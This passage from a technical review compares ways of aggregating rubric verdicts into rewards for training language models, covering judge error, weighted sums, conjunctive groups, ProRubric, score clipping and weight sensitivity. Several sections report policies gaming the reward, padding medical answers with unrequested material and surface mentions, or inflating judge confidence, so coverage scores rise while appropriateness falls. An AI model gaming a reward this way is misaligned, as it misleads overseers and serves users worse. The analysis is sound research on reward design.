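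More recent work also supports using the mean. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scores calculated from the judge's whole distribution over ratings usually beat the single rating it writes down. It also found that the best rating scale varied between judges and datasets, so a developer can't simply copy the scale from another project.

Neither paper trained a policy, but Zhang, Li and colleagues did, comparing ratings from 0 to 10 with yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion. Ratings gave the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of 8 with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but only 3 of 8 with Qwen2.5-3B. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Ratings produced fewer ties between answers in all eight training settings, but the verdicts were no more accurate overall, and those of GPT-OSS-20B were less accurate in all four of its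 settings. This is indirect evidence about uncertainty, because a middle rating such as 6 doesn't necessarily mean the judge was uncertain.

Breaking ties helps only if the answers differ in quality. If eight answers meet every criterion, yes-or-no verdicts give them equal rewards and produce no update. The judge's probabilities might still range from 0.97 to 0.99, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would scale up these small differences into full-sized advantages. A developer who uses graded verdicts in GRPO could skip groups in which the rewards hardly vary.

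### How judge errors pass through each rule

Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on each of 20 criteria and its errors are independent. A perfect answer averages 0.95 under an equally weighted sum, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under a pass-all rule, it passes with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

That comparison makes the pass-all rule look worse than it is, because training depends on how answers rank. The table compares the perfect answer with one that fails a single criterion.

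| | Sum | Pass-all |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the perfect answer | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Average reward of the answer with one failure | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Perfect answer scores higher | 63% | 35% |
| Tie | 23% | 64% |
| Perfect answer scores lower | 14% | 1% |

Under pass-all, the judge's errors mostly cause ties, which waste the samples. Under the sum, they more often give the worse answer the higher reward, which trains the policy in the wrong direction. When two answers get different rewards, the better one gets the higher reward 97% of the time with pass-all and 82% with the sum.

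Correlated errors reverse part of this. If the judge wrongly fails all 20 items 5% of the time and otherwise makes no mistakes, a perfect answer passes 95% of the time under pass-all. The sum still averages 0.95, but its standard deviation rises to 0.22 because the errors no longer cancel out.

The minimum rule turns noise into a downward bias. If all 20 graded verdicts should be 0.9 and have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest one averages about 0.81. With five verdicts, it averages 0.84. Repeated sampling helps more under this rule than under a sum, which already averages over the criteria.

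Dash and colleagues prove a related result about checklists. If the errors are independent, the average of $K$ yes-or-no verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, compared with up to $1/4$ for a single verdict on the whole answer. But the average also gives credit to incomplete answers. If only complete answers should earn a reward, this credit is an error too. For an incomplete answer with an average checklist score of $\bar s$, they guarantee that the checklist gives the more accurate update if

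$$\bar s^{\,2} + \frac{1}{4K} \le f$$

where $f$ is the rate at which the single verdict wrongly passes incomplete answers. With the judge above, an answer that meets 19 of 20 criteria has an average score of 0.905, so the guarantee applies only if the single verdict is wrong at least 83% of the time. For an answer that meets 5 of 20, 9% is enough. Partial credit causes most of this error for near misses, and averaging more verdicts cannot remove it. A developer who wants to reward partial success would not count it as an error at all.

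### When probabilities can be multiplied

A developer might keep uncertainty in a pass-all rule by multiplying the judge's probabilities of "yes" for each criterion. The product equals the chance that the answer meets all the criteria only if the criteria are independent, meaning that learning the answer meets one would not change the probabilities of the others.

This often fails when several criteria depend on the same doubtful sentence. Suppose an answer tells the parent to have the baby "seen today", and the judge gives 0.6 both to "recommends urgent care" and to "gives a suitable time frame". If both depend on whether "today" is soon enough, they are true or false together, and the chance that both hold is 0.6. The product is 0.36. In general, the chance that all $n$ criteria hold lies between

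$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_j p_j - (n-1)\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_j\, p_j$$

If 20 criteria each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are met can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, and the product is 0.36. The product also counts the same doubt repeatedly when criteria overlap. If a rubric contains three versions of a requirement with a probability of 0.6, they multiply the reward by 0.22 instead of 0.6. The soft gates in GEAR also multiply probabilities, so duplicated parent criteria would cause the same problem.

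The expected value of a sum does not depend on whether the verdicts are independent. For a pass-all rule, a developer could have the judge mark the complete list several times and use the share of runs in which every verdict is "yes" as the reward. This preserves correlations between verdicts, which multiplying their probabilities ignores, but it also preserves any halo effect.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

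With graded verdicts, equally weighted criteria have unequal influence on the reward if the judge's scores separate good answers from bad ones more widely on some criteria than on others. Fan and colleagues call this reward gain imbalance. They define the gain $\Delta_k$ as the gap in average score between answers that truly meet criterion $k$ and answers that don't. Their score is the log-probability margin between "Yes" and "No", without conversion to a probability. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

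An invented example has three equally weighted criteria with gains of 30, 10 and 5. An unmet criterion scores −5.

| Criterion | Gain | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −5 (not met) | 25 (met) |
| 2 | 10 | 5 (met) | −5 (not met) |
| 3 | 5 | 0 (met) | −5 (not met) |
| Average | 15 | 0 | 5 |

X meets two criteria and Y only one, but Y has the higher reward. Fan and colleagues split the difference between the rewards of two answers $i$ and $j$ into three parts:

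$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

$Y_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ is the number of criteria the answer meets. $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the distance between a score and the average for answers with the same true verdict. For X and Y, the base signal is +5, the imbalance is −10 and the residual is zero, which add up to the difference of −5.

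The imbalance can also help when the better answer meets the criteria with large gains. Fan and colleagues tested this on PointRubric, a dataset that includes the true verdict for every criterion. With Mistral-7B, the reward ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer and 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

The decomposition also shows why making all the gains equal lowered Mistral-7B's ranking accuracy in the earlier test. The rescaling sets the imbalance to zero but magnifies the residuals of criteria with small gains. On criterion 3 in the example, an error of 6 points becomes 1.2, which is more than meeting a criterion is worth. The rescaling also reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 37.0% to 22.0% with a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on a second dataset.

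### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute, using a method they call dual-center clipping. For each group of answers, it works in four steps:

1. Sort all the scores, across answers and criteria.
2. Split them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance of the scores from the median of their own cluster.
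3. Raise every score below the lower median to that median, and reduce every score above the upper median to that one.
4. Calculate the usual weighted average.

If X and Y belonged to a larger group with medians of −5 and 7, Y's score of 25 would become 7. Y's average would drop from 5 to −1, and X would win with 0.

The table compares four ways of entering the same judgments into an equally weighted sum. The first four columns of results give the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly. RubricHub-6 has six answers per prompt and 16 criteria. The last column gives the average WritingBench score after Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B using GRPO, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 before this training.

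| Verdict | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 | – |
| Probability | 74.6 | 13.5 | 85.1 | 36.1 | 48.5 |
| Raw margin | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 | 45.8 |
| Clipped margin | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 | 52.2 |

Graded verdicts rank answers far better than yes-or-no verdicts, although this measure penalizes ties heavily, since it counts a whole group as misranked if two unequal answers tie. The probabilities again help mostly by breaking ties. They corrected at most 15% of the pairs that yes-or-no verdicts put in the wrong order, while clipping corrected 19% to 36%. Most of the probabilities are extreme, so small differences near 0 and 1 decide many rankings. For Mistral on PointRubric, 94% were above 0.98 or below 0.02.

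The training gains from clipping are large compared with the variation between runs. Each method was run three times, with a standard deviation of at most 0.42 points. The experiment shows which graded verdict works best for one policy, one judge and one type of task, but it doesn't show that graded verdicts beat yes-or-no verdicts, because it didn't test the latter.

Clipping also seems to improve ranking too little to explain the 6.4-point lead over raw margins. Among about 6,000 pairs that Fan and colleagues examined, it corrected the ranking of 74 and made the ranking of 35 wrong. Clipping does keep one extreme score from shrinking the differences in advantage between the other answers, as a floor under negative rewards does.

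Another possible reason is that raw margins keep rewarding the policy for increasing the judge's confidence when it is already almost certain. If more emphatic wording raises the margin on a criterion from 10 to 20, the probability of "yes" rises by less than 0.0001, but the criterion contributes twice as many points. An upper limit removes this incentive. In the ranking tests, clipping only the high scores got 1,004 of 1,964 groups entirely correct, compared with 1,007 for clipping both ends, but Fan and colleagues did not train a policy with only the high scores clipped.

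## If only the aggregation rule changes, does the trained model change?

Fan and colleagues kept the same rubrics and judge and got a better writing model just by clipping the judge's scores before adding them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a larger change. It trains models on one set of medical rubrics, using a weighted sum, conjunctive groups of the same criteria, and holistic judgment. It also tests its own method, ProRubric, which groups and rewrites the criteria.

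### Two measures of a medical answer

The policies were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the prompts and rubrics came from the medical part of RubricHub. GRPO ran for 300 steps with eight answers per prompt, and the researchers trained each model three times. The model Doubao-mini judged the answers during training.

The finished models received two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to apply across conversations. These cover, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. Training used neither set, but the coverage criteria are much more similar to the training rubrics.

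DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the trained models' answers on both measures, and no clinician scored them. The researchers compared the judge with physicians on older answers that physicians had marked. On a scale that counts "met" and "not met" equally, the judge's agreement with the physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its agreement was lowest on whether an answer has the right depth for the question, at 0.45 compared with 0.57 for the average physician.

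The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Holistic judgment of the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

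The aggregation rule does change the trained model, though no rule came close to restoring the untrained model's appropriateness. Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by 28.1. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of that loss, and holistic judgment recovered 38%. Even the worst of the three grouped runs scored higher for appropriateness (31.9) than the best weighted-sum run (28.4). Results were similar for the larger model, whose appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the weighted sum, 40.9 with groups, 47.6 with holistic judgment and 45.8 with ProRubric.

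In response to the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the weighted-sum model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One requires an emergency referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the answer to ask for missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. The ProRubric model met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

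In a second set of training runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps under the weighted sum, but was still at 50.3 under ProRubric.

The untrained model scores high on appropriateness, but its answers are short and cautious, and they leave out most of what the coverage criteria ask for. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum model in 66% of decided comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. Against ProRubric, the untrained model won 33% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 80% with GPT-5.6-luna. The judges therefore agree that the weighted sum made the model worse, but disagree on whether ProRubric made it better.

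### Groups and failure clauses

ProRubric prepares each rubric once, before training. A language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where to send the patient. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward for groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$ is

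$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k} \qquad \text{with} \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

For a penalty criterion, complying means avoiding the fault. One published example concerns a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight | Fails if the answer, for example… |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | omits the advice to seek urgent evaluation |
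| Possible causes | 118 | lists only harmless causes |
| Examination and tests | 36 | omits CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that lists no urgent warning signs loses 10 of 233 points. Under ProRubric, the same answer loses 59 if that criterion belongs to the first group. But the group scores are still added together, so an answer that never recommends urgent evaluation can still get 75% of the reward from the other three groups, while one that handles only the emergency correctly gets 25%. ProRubric therefore limits how much other criteria in a group can make up for a failed one, but it doesn't make the whole reward depend on the most important decision.

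The last column of the table contains parts of the failure clauses. A failure clause comes at the end of a group's description and lists conditions under which the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. The researchers added these clauses partly because no ordinary criterion forbids burying the key advice under unrequested material. But none of the four clauses in the example limits length, and one even requires a closing summary.

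Deleting the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference smaller than the spread between ProRubric's own runs. The deletion was also incomplete, because it removed only sentences that matched certain phrases. Two other variants cast doubt on the value of strictness. Giving each group one of four grades instead of a yes or no produced 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage, nearly the same as ProRubric. Merging everything into a single group produced 36.9 for appropriateness and 33.5 for coverage. The lower coverage may come from sparse rewards, since in about two thirds of the sets of eight answers, all eight received the same score.

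The judge also applies the conjunction itself, instead of a program combining separate verdicts. For the unchanged criteria, the judge reads the items of a group together, is told that all must hold, and returns one verdict. With the weighted sum, the same judge returns one verdict per criterion. The experiment thus changes both the judge's question and the formula. No variant multiplies the separate verdicts, so reading related criteria together may be what helps. The good results for holistic judgment and for grades fit that explanation.

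### What the rewards favored before training

The edit test on 300 clinical cases, used earlier to compare the weighted sum with groups, also covered the other two rewards. The figures are average changes in reward, in points.

| Edit to the untrained model's answer | Weighted sum | Holistic | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
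| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

If the effects are additive, an answer that drops the key recommendation and names one more item gains about six points under the weighted sum and nothing under ProRubric. The holistic judge penalized the needless test even though no rubric clause forbids it, so it used medical judgment beyond the rubric. None of these rewards penalizes dropping the key recommendation by much, which is a poor result for any rule meant to protect the most important part of an answer.

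The researchers also added correct, relevant material that the user had not asked for. Across 35 medical answers, with additions of similar size, this raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. The sample is small, but the result helps to explain why ProRubric's answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Its groups remove most of the reward for superficial mentions but keep the reward for writing more.

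### Could something else explain the loss?

Answer length probably doesn't fully explain the weighted-sum model's low appropriateness score. Halving the limit on answer length made the model write 42% less, but its score was 27.1, hardly better than before. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show how the weighted-sum model would score at that length. However, the grouped and holistic models wrote nearly as much as the weighted-sum model and scored about nine to eleven points higher. When the ProRubric and weighted-sum models both had to answer within 2,048 tokens, the blind judge preferred ProRubric in 83% of decided comparisons.

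A KL penalty limits drift from a reference model and, if strong enough, protects appropriateness. Each cell gives appropriateness first and coverage second.

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

With the penalty at 0.04, both models stay close to the untrained one, which scored 54.1 and 26.6, and the aggregation rule matters much less. Before the runs, the researchers had predicted a gap of at least five points at this setting, but the actual gap was 4.3. The row for 0.01 may interest developers most, because ProRubric gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 of appropriateness, a far better trade-off than without the penalty.

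**Different weights** did not help when the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into penalties. Appropriateness was 25.3. Fan and colleagues also found little benefit from written importance weights when they ranked existing answers. Compared with equal weights, their benchmark's official weights raised the share of perfectly ranked groups in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. Neither test included a dominant weight.

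The judge affects the size of the loss but not its direction. The table gives appropriateness according to three judges, including Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the judge used in training.

| Model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
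| Holistic | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |

All three judges rank the untrained model first and the weighted sum last. They disagree about the order of the three alternatives, so the evidence for changing the rule is stronger than the evidence for ProRubric in particular. Doubao-lite's scores show almost no loss from holistic judgment, but it is also the judge most likely to share the training judge's errors. Doubao-lite passed the weighted-sum model's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 44% to 46% of all the physicians' desirable criteria, compared with 28% for the untrained model's answers.

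The training data cannot be the whole cause either. RubricHub comes with example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. A model trained to imitate them reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and matched ProRubric's coverage. Imitation has a fixed target, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can keep adding material as long as the reward rises. Outside medicine, imitation had mixed results. With Qwen3-8B, the imitating model beat ProRubric by two points on Arena-Hard but lost 12 points on the science test GPQA-Diamond, where ProRubric gained 7.

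Another experiment weakens the claim that aggregation is the main problem. The researchers added a criterion to every rubric that requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. With an ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 and coverage from 32.1 to 33.7, about as much as with grouping. Scores rose even though the training judge applied the criterion badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the training judge had failed on this criterion, and considered 52% of those failures unjustified.

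The researchers leave this criterion out of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the consensus criteria. That is fair when comparing methods, but a developer could add it. The result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation of a similar reversal, which they attributed to what rubrics leave out. The two remedies also work together, since adding the criterion raised holistic judgment to 44.1 and ProRubric to 43.1.

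### Science, dialogue and writing

HealthBench's consensus criteria apply only to medicine, so the researchers used a second measure to compare four domains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked 200 answers per domain against four criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The middle columns show the change from the untrained model over three runs. The last column shows how much better grouping the unchanged criteria did than the weighted sum in one run.

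| Domain | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Groups minus weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +11.0 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | +2.6 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +7.6 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.5 |

In dialogue, regrouping the criteria removed the loss. Holistic judgment gained five to six points, most of which made up the same loss. In science, neither change helped much. Holistic judgment gained 0.5 to 3.2 points over the weighted sum, and rewriting the criteria one by one while still adding them gained about two. The only large gain was 7.5 points, from ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria.

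The researchers suggest that checking several science criteria at once overburdens the judge, because each criterion requires a whole derivation. The science rubrics also average only 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, which leaves less to group. A third possibility is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro favors answers from models trained on its own wording, because it wrote ProRubric's descriptions and scored the results. Using another model's descriptions made little difference in medicine (38.1 against 39.8 in a single run), but the researchers did not repeat this check in science.

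The evidence is also mixed on whether the science answers got worse. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the weighted-sum model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs. On the same prompts, the pass rate for avoiding unhelpful material fell by about 35 points, while the rate for addressing the main request rose by one point. The answers became more complete but less focused. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of a scientific topic, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

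Writing is the exception to the pattern. It improved with training, and both blind judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, even though unrequested additions raised the weighted-sum reward by 18.9 points and lowered the pass rate for avoiding unhelpful material by 37.5, more than in any other domain. The untrained model had the most room to improve in writing. The paper also suggests that the trained model may work new material into the text instead of appending it as other models do, but leaves the question open. The edit test can show which changes raise a reward, but it can't predict on its own whether training will make the answers better or worse.

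For the smaller model, ProRubric beat the weighted sum by an average of 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4) across seven ordinary benchmarks from the four domains. A developer looking only at such averages would see little difference between the rules.

### Why hard gates lost to sums elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with two other studies. Lv and colleagues found that the hard gates they tested did worse than a flat sum, and Huang and colleagues found the same for the veto and the minimum rule. The studies differ in what they measured, the kind of gate and the judge.

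Neither of the other two papers measured appropriateness with the consensus criteria. Their HealthBench scores correspond roughly to coverage, which a sum rewards directly. This can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gave the groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* higher coverage than the sum. Doubao-lite, however, scored the sum higher, at 55.8 to 53.7. Lv and colleagues found the same 2.1-point gap on HealthBench with Qwen2.5-7B, where the flat sum scored 56.7 and the hard gates 54.6. In several other comparisons, Doubao-lite gave more credit to the model with the longer answers. A judge with this tendency could make a sum look better than groups on coverage. But Lv and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score their medical answers with HealthBench's official procedure, and the flat sum still won, 55.2 to 53.6.

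In Huang and colleagues' results, the effect of changing the aggregation rule depends on the benchmark. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the minimum rule trailed equal weights by only 0.1 to 1.1 points and the veto by 0.9 to 2.8. For the largest model, the veto averaged 4.1 points below equal weights over six benchmarks, and about two thirds of that gap came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a general chat benchmark. There the veto scored 57.5, equal weights 73.6 and the untrained model 63.4, so training with the veto made the model worse at general chat.

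The second difference is the kind of gate.

| Rule | What a failure cancels | Where the rule acts | Compared with a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive groups, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | the group's credit | in the judge's instructions | better |
| Hard gates, Lv and colleagues | the credit or penalty of dependent criteria | in the formula | worse |
| Veto, Huang and colleagues | the reward, if a hard rule fails | in the formula | worse |

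The rule written into the judge's instructions outperformed the rules applied in the formula, plausibly because a judge can overlook trivial shortfalls that a formula would count. If a policy meets each of eight criteria 80% of the time, independently, a program that requires all eight will pass only about 17% of its answers. A judge that considers all eight together may pass more. None of these studies tests this explanation by training two models on the same groups, one with the judge's joint verdict as the reward and the other with the product of its separate verdicts.

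The conflict is also smaller than it seems, since neither side's evidence favors strictness itself. Grades worked as well as yes-or-no verdicts for ProRubric's groups, and Lv and colleagues' soft gates beat both the hard gates and the flat sum. Three other soft ways of combining several parent criteria did worse than Lv and colleagues' own formula but beat the flat sum by at least 2.4 points. In both studies, making the credit for one criterion depend on related criteria helped.

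The third difference is the judge. Lv and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and asked it about at most four criteria per request. If it often marked satisfied criteria as failed, hard gates would have magnified those errors. When they replaced all the Qwen models used to build the links, judge and evaluate, the soft gates still led the flat sum by 5.9 points. But they report no hard-gate results for that test, so the effect of a better judge on hard gates remains unknown. Hard gates still scored below the flat sum with a larger policy, averaging 66.7 against 69.1 in a single run with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

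No experiment tests a gate on one critical medical decision and then measures appropriateness. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, high scores in other groups can still make up for a missed emergency, and the other two studies did not use the consensus criteria. The case for training with such a gate therefore rests on arguments about what should count as acceptable.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

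Training the weighted-sum and ProRubric models again with the same random seeds gave appropriateness scores of 24.3 and 35.7, close to the original 26.0 and 36.8. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment yet.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* provides the closest independent evidence. It found that holistic judgment beat the weighted sum after an adjustment for length, which supports the claim that a weighted sum encourages long answers in medicine. The experiment used a much larger policy, built from Gemma-4-31B-IT, and rubrics written by the model Kimi-K3 for simulated consultations. Without the adjustment, however, the weighted sum scored higher, whereas holistic judgment had the higher coverage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The KMed team also didn't test conjunctive groups or report the consensus criteria separately.

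Rubric training can also reduce a model's medical knowledge. The KMed team cites an earlier project, ConRub-Med, in which such training raised Qwen3-32B's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its accuracy on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 22.4% to 17.6%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a smaller drop on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The weighted sum lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65.2% to 62.6%, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1%. Neither rule changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

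## How can one find the trade-offs that a single score hides?

In the medical experiments of the previous section, training with a weighted sum raised coverage while appropriateness fell by half. The researchers could see this only because they measured both. Most training logs and leaderboards show one number, which a developer gets by averaging the verdicts three times:

$$\bar R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_x}_{\text{prompts}}\ \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i}_{\text{answers}}\ \underbrace{\frac{1}{W_x}\sum_j w_{xj}\, v_{xij}}_{\text{criteria}}$$

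Here each of $M$ prompts has $N$ answers, and $W_x$ is the total positive weight in the rubric for prompt $x$. Summing over criteria hides which ones an answer failed. Averaging over answers hides how often bad answers occur, and averaging over prompts hides which prompts they occur on.

Suppose two policies answer many questions like the worried parent's, and the fever rubric applies to all of them.

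| | Policy S | Policy T |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | all cover urgent care, the thermometer and fluids | 60% cover everything, 40% lack only urgent care |
| Rewards | always 0.8 | 1.0 or 0.5 |
| Mean reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Answers without urgent care | 0% | 40% |

Policy T might omit urgent care in 40% of its answers to every question, or in all of its answers to 40% of the questions. GRPO cannot correct omissions that occur in every answer to a question.

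### Putting the exchange rates into words

In a weighted sum, the exchange rate between two criteria is the ratio of their weights. Stating such rates in familiar units makes them easier to question, as Ravallion's calculations for the 2010 Human Development Index show. In Zimbabwe, an extra year of life expectancy added as much to the index as $0.51 of annual income per person, so a policy that raised incomes by $0.52 and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. In the richest countries, a year was worth about $9,000. The highest valuation was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average incomes differed only by a factor of 460.

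A developer can review a rubric in the same way:

1. For each serious failure, find the smallest sets of other criteria that make up for it.
2. Turn each set into a pair of answers with equal scores.
3. Ask a domain expert which answer is better, without showing the scores.
4. Where the expert clearly prefers one, change the weights. If no amount of other advice could make up for the failure, use a gate.

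In the fever rubric, one such pair is an answer that recommends a cold bath but explains the thermometer and mentions fluids, and an answer that does none of these. An expert can't review 20,000 rubrics this way, but can check a sample of them and the trade-off rates between importance labels. With the training weights of Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, four optional criteria outweigh an essential one. If the formula is not a sum, the rates depend on the answer, so the pairs should include both weak and strong answers.

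The review shows which trade-offs the formula allows, but not which ones the policy will make. The edit test in the previous section gives some indication of that before training.

### Stated weights and actual influence

A criterion's effective weight can differ widely from its written one. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured this gap in six composite indicators. For an index $y$ and one of its components $x_i$, they calculate

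$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\right)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

$S_i$ is the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if the component were fixed. If the relationship is linear, $S_i$ is the squared correlation between the component and the index.

One of their cases is the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. The components are correlated, so their shares overlap and add up to more than 100%. The third column rescales them to 100%. The last column, calculated from the weights, shows what the shares would be if the components varied equally and were uncorrelated. These shares still differ from the weights because $S_i$ depends on the square of each weight.

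| Component | Stated weight | Actual influence | Influence if uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics' opinions | 40% | 36% | 63% |
| Recruiters' opinions | 10% | 24% | 4% |
| Teachers per student | 20% | 9% | 16% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| International staff | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| International students | 5% | 7% | 1% |

The ratio of teachers to students, the ranking's main measure of teaching, has less than half the influence its weight suggests. Recruiters' opinions have more than twice the influence their weight suggests, presumably because recruiters and academics tend to favor the same universities.

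Changing the weights often cannot close the gap between each component's stated and actual influence unless some weights are negative, which would penalize good performance on those components. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights needed for five indices and found this problem in four.

A developer can calculate the correlation between each verdict and the reward in the same way, but should not square it, because the sign matters. These are the correlations for the four answers to the fever question:

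| Criterion | Weight | Correlation with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| C (urgent care) | 5 | +0.58 |
| A (thermometer) | 2 | +0.58 |
| B (aspirin) | 2 | 0 |
| D (fluids) | 1 | 0 |
| N (cold bath) | −3 | +0.58 |

The cold-bath criterion has a negative weight but correlates positively with the reward, because the only answer that recommends a cold bath does well on everything else. Four answers are too few to prove much, but over thousands of answers, compared within their groups, a positive correlation for a fault would mean that training tends to reinforce answers containing it. This check doesn't work for a criterion that every answer meets or every answer fails, because the verdicts don't vary.

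### Varying the weights at random

Experts rarely know the right weights exactly, so a developer should find out whether the ranking depends on them. *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analysis*, part of a guide to composite indicators, describes the usual technique, which is to recalculate the indicator many times while randomly varying the uncertain assumptions. The developer can then estimate which assumptions cause most of the variation in the result.

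Suppose each weight in the fever rubric is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5 times its written value. The four answers then compare as follows.

| Comparison | How often the first answer wins |
|---|---|
| Answer 4 against Answer 1 | 100% |
| Answer 3 against Answer 1 | 95% |
| Answer 4 against Answer 2 | 88% |
| Answer 3 against Answer 2 | 87% |
| Answer 1 against Answer 2 | 50% |
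| Answer 3 against Answer 4 | 50% |

The lead of Answers 3 and 4 over the other two is fairly robust, but within each tied pair, either answer can come out ahead. The weight given to the cold bath accounts for 64% of the variance in the difference between Answers 3 and 4, so an expert with little time should settle that weight first.

Rankings of whole models need more care, because independent changes to the weights average out over prompts. Suppose random weights typically change the score difference between two models by 0.1 on each prompt. Over 1,000 prompts with independent draws, the average difference changes by only about 0.003, so any ranking looks stable. But if experts undervalue all penalties in the same way, the error does not average out. The developer should therefore also multiply all weights of one kind, such as all penalties, by the same random factor.

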